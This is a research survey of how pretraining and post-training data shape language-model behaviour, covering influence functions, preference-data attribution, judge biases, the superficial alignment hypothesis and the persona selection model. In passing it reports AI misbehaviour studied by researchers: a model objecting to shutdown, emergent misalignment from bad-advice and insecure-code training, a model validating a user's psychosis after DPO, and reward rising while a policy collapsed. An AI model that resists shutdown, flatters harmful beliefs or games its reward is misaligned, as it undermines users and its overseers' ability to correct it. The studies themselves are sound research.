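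In an invented model with one parameter, the slope of f is 3, the slope of the loss on z is −2 and H is 4. The influence is 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5, so with 1,000 training examples, another copy of z raises f by 0.0015. If the rest of the data constrained the parameter less and H were 0.5, the extra copy would raise f by 0.012.

Grosse and colleagues looked for pretraining text that influenced an assistant's objection to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the passages ranked most influential mostly shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included one story about a ship's computer parting from its crew and another about a man close to death in a desert. Influence was generally spread over many passages.

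The formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, which is untrue of large neural networks. In practice it approximates a small change near the trained parameters, and it can poorly predict the results of real retraining. Grosse and colleagues also calculated influence only for the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant gave the answer. Their results therefore cannot show how much of the answer came from pretraining data and how much from preference data.

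Paulo and colleagues checked influence scores by retraining. Removing the fifth of the bad-advice examples with the highest scores lowered misalignment from 45% to about 40%, while removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore help identify which examples cause misalignment. Scores from one model worked less well for choosing examples to remove from another model's training data, so an example's influence partly depends on the model.

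Two examples can also have similar gradients because they share a format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested five question sets in each of seven answer formats. After they corrected for noise, the cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same type of format, and near zero for the same task in different types. A method based on gradient similarity may therefore pick out multiple-choice examples because the test is multiple choice.

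### Probe-based attribution

Xiao and Aranguri's alternative compares the model's internal activations. Let h(x, y) be the SFT checkpoint's activations for a prompt and answer, averaged over tokens. They used 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied, and calculated

b = average of [h(x, y_DPO) − h(x, y_SFT)]

This vector, the probe, represents the change in behaviour. For each comparison i in the training data, they calculated the corresponding difference between the chosen answer A and the rejected answer B:

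dᵢ = h(xᵢ, Aᵢ) − h(xᵢ, Bᵢ)

The score is the cosine of the angle between b and dᵢ. It is high when the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in the same way that the DPO model's answers differ from the SFT model's. In the top-ranked comparisons, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

They then tested the ranking by retraining. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 comparisons reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by a gradient method or a language model judge. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those comparisons reduced it by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing every comparison that involved any of four suspect models reduced the behaviour by 84%. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30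 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

According to *Concept Influence* (2026), simple probe methods are first-order approximations of an influence-function method that targets a concept inside the model, and run about 20 times faster.

A high score suggests that an example caused a behaviour, but retraining is needed to confirm it, because some example will rank first whatever the behaviour. *Where do LLM values come from* applies the Goodfire method to a case in which Olmo 3 began to validate a user's psychosis after DPO. The top-ranked comparison favoured compliance and the bottom-ranked one favoured refusal, but the scores do not show why the data favouring compliance outweighed the data favouring refusal.

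### Data from reinforcement learning

Influence functions assume a fixed training set. But during reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, so removing one can change all the later ones.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in this setting by teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". Ten demonstrations established the link, and reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some early answers that contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal deliberately concentrated the behaviour's cause because earlier work had found sycophancy too widely spread across preference data to filter out.

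Gradient methods aimed at the behaviour found the rewarded answers at more than four times the rate of chance. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, also exceeded four times that rate. Gradients were large in steps where rewards varied within groups of answers, and the planted bonus created that variation. The methods had mostly detected which steps changed the model, and could not identify which answers within a step mattered.

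Scoring each answer separately gave unstable results. For one checkpoint, after a correction for fluency, the scores ranked an answer with the behaviour above one without it 62% of the time. This fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, when Nautiyal sampled new answers from the same checkpoint. Yet the rewarded answers did cause the behaviour. In a closely matched experiment, retraining without them lowered it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random answers had no effect.

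These results come from one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a more promising use of influence scores, which is to discard answers with suspect reasoning during PPO. This can improve training even if the scores do not correctly identify what caused a particular behaviour.

### Choosing an outcome measure

All these designs need a measure of behaviour. A common one is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The chat-trained model solved 14.7% of test problems and the mathematics-trained model 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the chat-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's 0.24% of the time.

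Formatting alone can sway a model judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Three judges favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, human annotators also often preferred longer answers. When the annotators rated two answers as equal and a judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time.

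These biases matter when researchers try to credit a preference dataset with an improvement. If the dataset's chosen answers tend to be longer than the rejected ones, training on it may raise the win rate only because the model's answers get longer.

Reward-model accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several findings that higher accuracy does not necessarily produce a better language model after RLHF. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy correlated with performance at 0.87 when a reward model only had to pick the best of 16 answers, but predicted results after PPO poorly, especially when the reward model and the language model came from different starting models. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar accuracy. A language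 model trained with one kept improving, while the same model trained with the other collapsed even as its reward rose.

KL divergence from the reference model does not show whether a change is good. The figure also depends on which model's answers are used, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) makes this explicit by comparing the models in both directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model starts an answer with a refusal 99% of the time and the trained model does so 50% of the time. The divergence is 1.61 when averaged over the trained model's choices and 0.64 when averaged over the reference model's. Averaging over a whole answer can also hide a change at its start. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that the divergence between a DPO model and its reference is concentrated in the first tokens.

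Benchmarks with known answers do not depend on a judge's preferences, but they miss changes in behaviour they do not test. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 comparisons, harmful compliance fell by 63%, while scores on mathematics and instruction-following barely changed.

Researchers can also describe a situation and record what the model does, but the result depends heavily on the wording, as the 50-word limit showed. General habits can also look like specific values. In the values test used on Olmo 3, the answer that most favoured certain values was usually a refusal, so a model that often refused appeared to hold all of those values. Rewriting the queries to avoid refusals weakened this pattern but did not remove it.

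### A two-by-two example

Retraining can separate the effects of pretraining and preference data if researchers cross them. Suppose a team pretrains one model on ordinary text and another on the same text plus documents about assistants that decline harmful requests. It then trains each model on two preference sets, one general and one that favours refusing such requests. These invented figures give the share of harmful requests that each final model refuses:

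| Pretraining set | General comparisons | Refusal comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 20% | 80% |
| Text with added documents | 50% | 94% |

The average effect of each change, in percentage points, is

Preference data: [(80 − 20) + (94 − 50)] / 2 = 52

Pretraining data: [(50 − 20) + (94 − 80)] / 2 = 22

The interaction is the difference between the effects of the refusal comparisons on the two pretrained models:

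(94 − 50) − (80 − 20) = −16

The added documents raise refusals by 30 points with general comparisons but by only 14 with refusal comparisons. A team that tested the documents only with refusal comparisons would miss more than half of the 30-point effect.

Part of this interaction comes from measuring in percentage points, since a model that already refuses 80% of requests has little room to improve. The added documents multiply the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) by 4 with general comparisons, from 0.25 to 1, and by 3.9 with refusal comparisons, from 4 to 15.7, so the interaction almost disappears when measured in odds. Percentage points are better for counting harmful answers, but they can make two independent effects look as if they interfere.

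The interaction is also harder to measure than the average effects. If the results of otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, one run per cell would give a standard error of 5 points for each average effect and 10 for the interaction. Four independent runs per cell would halve both. Repeating only the preference training takes much less compute, but it would not average out chance differences between the two pretraining runs.

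Fully crossed experiments on pretraining data are rare because training a base model costs hundreds of times as much as a DPO run, so researchers more often reuse existing base models. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on combinations of several base models and two preference sets. The choice of base model affected mathematics far more than the choice of preference set did, while one preference set helped more with safety and the other with factual accuracy. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* (2026) reports that DPO on public preference sets raised general performance but reduced resistance to certain harmful requests in models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Existing models differ in much more than one pretraining dataset, so such experiments cannot identify which part of pretraining mattered.

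### Order, learning rate and content

The order of training stages makes their effects harder to compare. Preference training usually comes after SFT, so the final model reflects its effects before further training can weaken them. In Olmo 3, DPO partly reversed the safety gains from SFT, but this does not establish that preference comparisons are inherently stronger than demonstrations. Testing that would require changing the order or adding further training after DPO.

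Learning rates also differ. Paulo and colleagues used a peak rate of 10⁻⁴ for SFT, while Malik and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁷ for PPO, more than 300 times lower. The ratio exaggerates the practical difference, because the SFT runs trained only a small set of added parameters, which usually calls for a higher rate. Still, the effect of each example depends partly on the learning rate the developers chose.

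Datasets of different sizes usually differ in content too, so comparing InstructGPT with the FLAN model, for example, cannot isolate the effect of size. Content can matter a great deal even when size is fixed. In the bad-advice experiments, training on one selected 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% produced 20%.

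## Why can so little data change behaviour so much?

The usual explanation is that pretraining already gives a model nearly all the knowledge and skill an assistant needs, so later training only has to bring them out. This would explain why a few tens of thousands of prompts were enough to make InstructGPT so much more useful than GPT-3. The explanation works well for an assistant's manner and many of its refusals, but less well for mathematics and multi-step reasoning, which keep improving as developers add examples.

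### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write a helpful answer, and alignment makes it do so instead of continuing the question as, say, a forum thread or an exam paper.

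If so, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 in a uniform, helpful tone, and drew the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They used no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning.

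Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants of April 2023 on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written demonstrations. Quality and variety seemed to matter more than quantity. In tests on a smaller model, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind brought sharply diminishing returns.

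The 43% includes ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer outright in the other 57% of cases. They chose the answer they liked better, and answers were not checked against known correct ones. Safety was weaker than general helpfulness. Thirteen of the demonstrations fully or partly declined a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

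### Alignment by prompt alone

If alignment only selects a format, a good prompt might produce the same behaviour without further training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with answers in a typical assistant's style: a friendly opening, often a numbered list, and a closing summary. One question is how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer explains the ethical problem and offers constructive advice. The user's question follows, and the base model writes the answer.

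GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers to 1,000 test prompts from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, ahead of the 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, slightly ahead of the 4.67 for Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million comparisons. Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33, below the 4.47 for its chat version but well above the 2.90 it averaged without the examples.

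The prompt did worse on an established test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. These are some of their results:

| Base model | With URIAL, first turn | With URIAL, second turn | Tuned version, first turn | Tuned version, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
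| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn only on Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their original tests. Second-turn results were much worse for every model, probably because the prompt contains no multi-turn conversations. Adding two-turn examples narrowed that gap for the models on which the team tried them.

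URIAL also succeeded partly because Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalized repetition when generating text. Zhao and colleagues found that, with these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. The base model did much worse with more random sampling, while the tuned model scored about the same under all settings. Fine-tuning had therefore made good answers likely enough that they no longer depended on favourable settings.

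Other experiments suggest that the examples mainly convey what an answer looks like. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from the URIAL prompt and left only the answers, the score barely changed, from 6.99 to 6.94. When they paired each answer with the wrong question, it fell to 5.04. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that base models also learned to follow instructions in general when trained only on answers, or only on a narrow task such as writing poems from titles. Even a few simple rules that altered the model's token probabilities were enough. None of this data teaches how an answer should depend on a general instruction, so the model must have learned most of that in pretraining.

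### Three claims that need separate tests

People who call alignment superficial may mean that it needs little data, that it changes little inside the model, or that it teaches the model nothing new. Each can be true without the others. Nautiyal's ten demonstrations taught a small model to produce a nonsense word on cue. The model cannot have learned this in pretraining, so it learned something new from very little data. Reinforcement learning can run for weeks on answers that the model already writes occasionally, and perhaps teach it nothing new. Fine-tuning can also shift every weight in a network slightly and leave most of its output unchanged.

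LIMA and URIAL mainly support the claim that a small amount of data can change behaviour, and only for an assistant's general manner. Neither used preference comparisons, although models they were tested against did.

### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim about data on tasks with known answers, where accuracy rose with the number of examples according to the power law described earlier. To find out what the models learned from the extra examples, they fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 100 examples, 1,000 examples or the full training set from GSM8K, which has 7,500 training problems, and SubQA, which has 2,700 questions that each require linking several facts. The training answers all used the same format, breaking the problem into sub-questions before giving the result. GPT-4o then sorted each model's wrong answers by type of error.

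Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as more examples were added, up to the full training set. The model trained on 100 examples therefore set out its answers like worked solutions but got many of them wrong, so someone skimming its output could easily conclude that it had learned the task.

The type of example mattered too. Llama 3 8B reached 21% accuracy on SubQA after training on the 1,000 LIMA demonstrations and 36% after training on 1,000 SubQA examples.

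These results refute the claim that a few examples bring out everything a model can do. They don't show whether the later examples taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable. If a base model solves a type of problem once in ten attempts, training may raise that to nine in ten without teaching it a new method.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested knowledge directly, using questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when the base model's knowledge ends. Llama 3 8B answered eight of the 100 direct questions correctly. A copy fine-tuned on multi-step questions answered 32 correctly, although its fine-tuning data contained no information about the events. Either the base model had picked up some of the facts in pretraining and failed to use them, or the fine-tuned copy was better at guessing. The team also supplied the news, and reports that models with this reasoning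 training were better at absorbing and using it. Post-training can therefore add facts, which contradicts a literal reading of the hypothesis, although LIMA's phrase "almost entirely" allows for a few.

### How much changes inside the model

Lin and colleagues also examined where tuned and base models differ. They had a tuned model write an answer, then gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama 2 7B, that token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining differences involved words that convey style or caution, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot". Differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

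The percentages of shifted tokens understate the change, because the base model predicts each token from what the tuned model has already written, which pulls its predictions towards the tuned model's. For example, if someone asks for a phishing email, the base model would begin with "Sure", while the tuned model would begin with "I cannot". Once the answer begins with "I cannot", both models are likely to continue with much the same refusal. Only one or two tokens in an answer of 200 would then count as shifted, even though the base model on its own would have complied and the tuned model would have refused.

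Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate shallow changes from deep ones by where they occur in the network. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, and its last layer multiplies h by a matrix W to score every possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept everything that computes h as it was in the base model and adjusted only the last layer. They looked for the change ΔW that minimizes

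average of KL(P_tuned ‖ P_base+ΔW)

where the two P's are the next-token probabilities of the tuned model and of the adjusted base model. The adjusted model can choose different words, but it can't process the text any differently. The team counts whatever it gains as superficial knowledge, and whatever the tuned model can do beyond that as deeper knowledge. For Llama 2 7B, the results were as follows:

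| Version | School mathematics, accuracy | Truthful and informative answers | Harm score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| Base model fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| Base model with adjusted last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

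Averaged over the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the adjusted layer recovered 58% of the improvement in mathematics, 78% in truthfulness and all of it in safety. Refusing harmful requests in these models therefore required changing only the words the network produced, not how it processed the request. That may be one reason developers and attackers can remove refusals so easily.

Restyling improved the base model's mathematics a good deal, because a model that begins with "To find the total cost" is more likely to work step by step, but it didn't prevent an addition error in a problem about the total cost of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model simply added 68, 80 and 55. The adjusted model correctly multiplied each price by the number of dozens, getting 204, 160 and 330, but gave their sum as 894. Llama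 2-Chat gave the right total, 694.

The LIMA row shows why a small dataset's content matters. The 1,000 demonstrations slightly improved the other two scores but made the model more willing to carry out harmful requests. The 13 demonstrations of caution apparently had little effect alongside 987 demonstrations of compliance. The better safety result reported in LIMA came from testing a much larger model on only 30 prompts.

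Chen and colleagues' distinction between shallow and deep is debatable, though. The last layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights (32,000 possible tokens times the 4,096 numbers in h), so a change confined to it can still be large. Other features that later training brings out may sit deeper in the network but still come from pretraining.

### Measuring adaptation by the length of a program

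The dispute is hard to settle while "knowledge" and "superficial" have no agreed meaning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes to replace both with a length. Take a task T, such as answering school mathematics problems, and a program P that produces an answer P(x) to each problem x. The program's score is the average quality of its answers. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is

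C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program P with score(P) ≥ δ

For school mathematics at 90% accuracy this is presumably very large, because the program would need to contain everything required to read English and plan a solution. The conditional version allows the program to read the weights θ of a trained model without counting them towards its length:

C(T, δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program P, with access to θ, that scores at least δ

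The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks of practical interest, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small when θ is a pretrained model. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task.

No procedure can compute either quantity exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit, because the shortest one can't be longer. The researchers therefore wrote Python programs and counted the bits in each script and any files it needed, excluding standard software libraries.

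This measure puts several kinds of evidence on one scale. A LIMA-style program stores demonstrations, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the test questions. Another stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights to add to the model. A URIAL-style program stores a prompt and places it before each question. In the simplest version, each adapter weight counts as 16 bits. The model itself is used to compress demonstrations and prompts, so a passage it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. If the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 1/4, the answer takes 200 bits. Storing each token as its index in a 128,000-token vocabulary would take about 1,700. The higher the probability the model already gives an example, the fewer bits the example takes to store.

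Very short programs improved performance substantially. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models started at between 2.6% and 29.6% accuracy. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), most of which were the Python script, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), about the size of a single photograph, raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, demonstrations among medium-length ones and adapters among the longest.

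The researchers then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. With random weights, the best program they found for Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best scored 67.6% but was about 5 million bits long (625 kilobytes), and the best score on a test of following precise instructions took 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes). SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at around 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). After post-training, both models scored higher still, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) hardly improved on shorter ones. On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

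### Does this answer the critics?

It answers some of them and avoids others. In reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, the researchers point out that their own definition includes the target score, so a task can be simple to do fairly well but complex to do very well. Their results fit this. Raising the GSM8K score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program 275 times as long, and longer programs brought no substantial further gain. This reply accepts that a few examples don't exhaust a model's potential and drops the version of the hypothesis that said they did.

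The reply to Chen and colleagues is stronger. Retraining only the last layer produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. There is no reason to restrict the changes to one layer when measuring how much information adaptation needs. But Chen and colleagues were asking where the change happens, and program length is irrelevant to that question.

The new definition is also incomplete where LIMA's was vague, because it does not specify how short a program must be, or how high its score, for adaptation to count as superficial. The researchers deliberately leave these thresholds unset, and without them no result could show the hypothesis to be false. The researchers also can't estimate C(T, δ), the complexity without a model, so they have to assume that their tasks are complex.

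The comparison between checkpoints also needs care, because the 6.2-gigabyte program is in effect a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. SmolLM3's roughly 3 billion parameters take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The mathematics data used for the fine-tuning comes to only about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes. In principle, a program could store that data and repeat the fine-tuning, which would make it more than a thousand times shorter. The megabyte figures are therefore better evidence than the gigabyte one.

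The short programs for post-trained models depend on weights that tens of billions of tokens of post-training data had already changed. The researchers acknowledge that this data included training material for both tests in the comparison. Some of the information that a pretrained model needed from the program was already in the post-trained weights, so it doesn't count towards the program's length.

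Even when the program is short, the model may still learn something new. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games. The rules of Go and a training script make a short program, yet the network had no skill at Go until it had played a vast number of games against itself. Program length measures only the information someone has to supply, not how much the model works out during training, and the programs that store demonstrations do train the model before it answers. So the 151-kilobyte result is good evidence that adaptation needs little information, but much weaker evidence that the model already had every ability.

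### The persona selection model

In work published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose a persona selection model to explain what the small amount of information does. In their account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a novel, an interview or a forum argument requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

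On this view, a training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Some invented numbers show why a few examples could be enough. Suppose a base model assigns a 1% probability to the next speaker being a careful, helpful expert and 99% to someone else, and that the expert is twice as likely as the alternative to produce each demonstration. The odds on the expert start at 1 to 99 and double with every demonstration. After ten, they are 1,024 to 99, a probability of 91%. A character with a starting probability of one in a million would need 24 demonstrations to pass 90%. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the character's rarity, but no number would select a character that the model had never learned to represent.

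Real training differs from this calculation because demonstrations resemble one another, so each adds less evidence than the last. Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates probabilities over existing characters.

The idea fits some odd results. Emergent misalignment, for example, is what one would expect if the harmful training examples point to a malicious character. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can make it state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. But such explanations are easy to construct afterwards. If training on insecure code had left a model otherwise well behaved, one could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that keeps the insecure code but changes the prompts so that the user asks for it. The model learns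 to write nearly the same answers but doesn't become broadly misaligned, which fits the idea because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of bad character.

The persona selection model also predicts that a base model already represents the relevant traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on Olmo 3 7B. At 17 points in pretraining, they had the model write passages about an evil character and a harmless one, and took the difference between its average internal activations for the two. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour. They then added each difference, or persona vector, to the activations of a later version of the model and measured how far its answers moved towards the trait.

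Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. The humour vector developed much later than the evil one and was barely usable when pretraining ended. Vectors from the early checkpoints still worked on the finished Instruct model, even though the earliest pointed in a rather different direction from those at the end of pretraining. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encode emotions as clearly as their instruction-tuned versions do.

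The stages of post-training had different effects. SFT weakened only the rudeness vector, which fits the polite tone of most demonstrations. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened during DPO, when the model first learned from rejected answers, and reinforcement learning added little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes personas and that post-training mostly adjusts how strongly they are expressed. However, their test measures how far an artificial push moves the model. It is direct evidence that DPO made the model harder to push towards evil, but only indirect evidence of how often the model would behave badly without that push.

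A character learned in pretraining may still need post-training before it affects what the model does. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that even values deliberately taught during pretraining affected behaviour mostly after post-training.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In between, it might learn a simple mechanism that switches characters to serve some end, such as keeping users engaged, though no single character has that aim.

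The evidence does not show which of these views is correct. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had changed what the model writes even in the user's part of the conversation. This could mean that the Assistant's preferences affect how the model writes other characters, or that the network has preferences of its own.

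Comparisons of internal features also find a few that exist only after post-training, under 1% of the total in one study. Many of them relate to refusals, false information or the markers of the chat format. By this measure post-training changes little, but the changes include some of the behaviour that alignment data is meant to produce.

Whether post-training adds new abilities probably depends on the task and the amount of training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect the elicitation of existing abilities to explain less as developers put more computation into post-training. As of February 2026, after a year of rapid growth in post-training, they had not noticed the persona selection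 model becoming less accurate at predicting how assistants behave.

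## What does a comparison teach that a demonstration does not?

Most of the evidence that small datasets can change a model's behaviour comes from demonstrations and prompts, which show the model what a good answer looks like. A preference comparison also includes a worse answer, so what the model learns depends on how the two answers differ.

An SFT update on an answer A moves the parameters in the direction

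∇log π(A | x)

which makes everything about A more likely, including its mistakes. A DPO update on A and a rejected answer B moves them in the direction

∇log π(A | x) − ∇log π(B | x)

Suppose two answers to a shopping problem, A and B, both misread a price, but only A adds up the bill correctly. Imitating A teaches both the correct addition and the misreading. In the DPO update, the misreading affects the terms for A and B in much the same way, so it mostly cancels and the difference in addition remains. A model that already reads prices correctly could therefore get worse by imitating A but still learn something from comparing A with B.

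### Imitation and contrast on the same answers

While developing the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues trained one copy of an SFT checkpoint to imitate the chosen answers in their comparison set, and another copy with DPO to prefer those answers to the rejected ones. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks and three of the individual scores.

| Model | Average | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
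|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT, on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training the checkpoint to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers lowered its score on all ten benchmarks, although Qwen3 32B had outscored it on every one. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were still weaker than the demonstrations the checkpoint had already learned from. DPO used the same answers and raised the average score, mostly through gains in mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, but it lowered the score for following precise instructions slightly more than imitation did.

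The DPO model also solved more competition problems than the SFT model when each had up to 32 attempts per problem. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO enabled the model to solve new problems, rather than only making it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The test can't fully separate these two effects, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts would usually fail all 32.

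### Learning from weak answers

The Olmo team took its method of making pairs from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to an even weaker one, even if imitating the better answer would not help. The delta is the difference in quality between the two answers.

In one experiment, researchers took UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, and removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on a public leaderboard. They then trained the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on what remained. Training it to imitate the chosen answers cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the average to 64.5.

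In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with the number of bold headings, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer, and they trained copies of it on answers with known numbers of headings.

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2 headings | none | 2.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | none | 4.4 |
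| SFT | 9 headings | none | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |

A model trained with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two turned nearly every word into a heading, even though no answer in the training pairs had more than three. The pairs show that more headings are better but not how many to use, so how far the model moves depends on β, the learning rate and the length of training. Imitation isn't exact either, since a model trained on answers with nine headings produced almost 25.

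Geng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO using its own answers as the chosen ones and Llama 3.2 3B's as the rejected ones. The model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, although it never saw a chosen answer better than one it could already write. Swapping the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and training the model only to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the drop with swapped labels shows that it depended on which answers were labelled as chosen.

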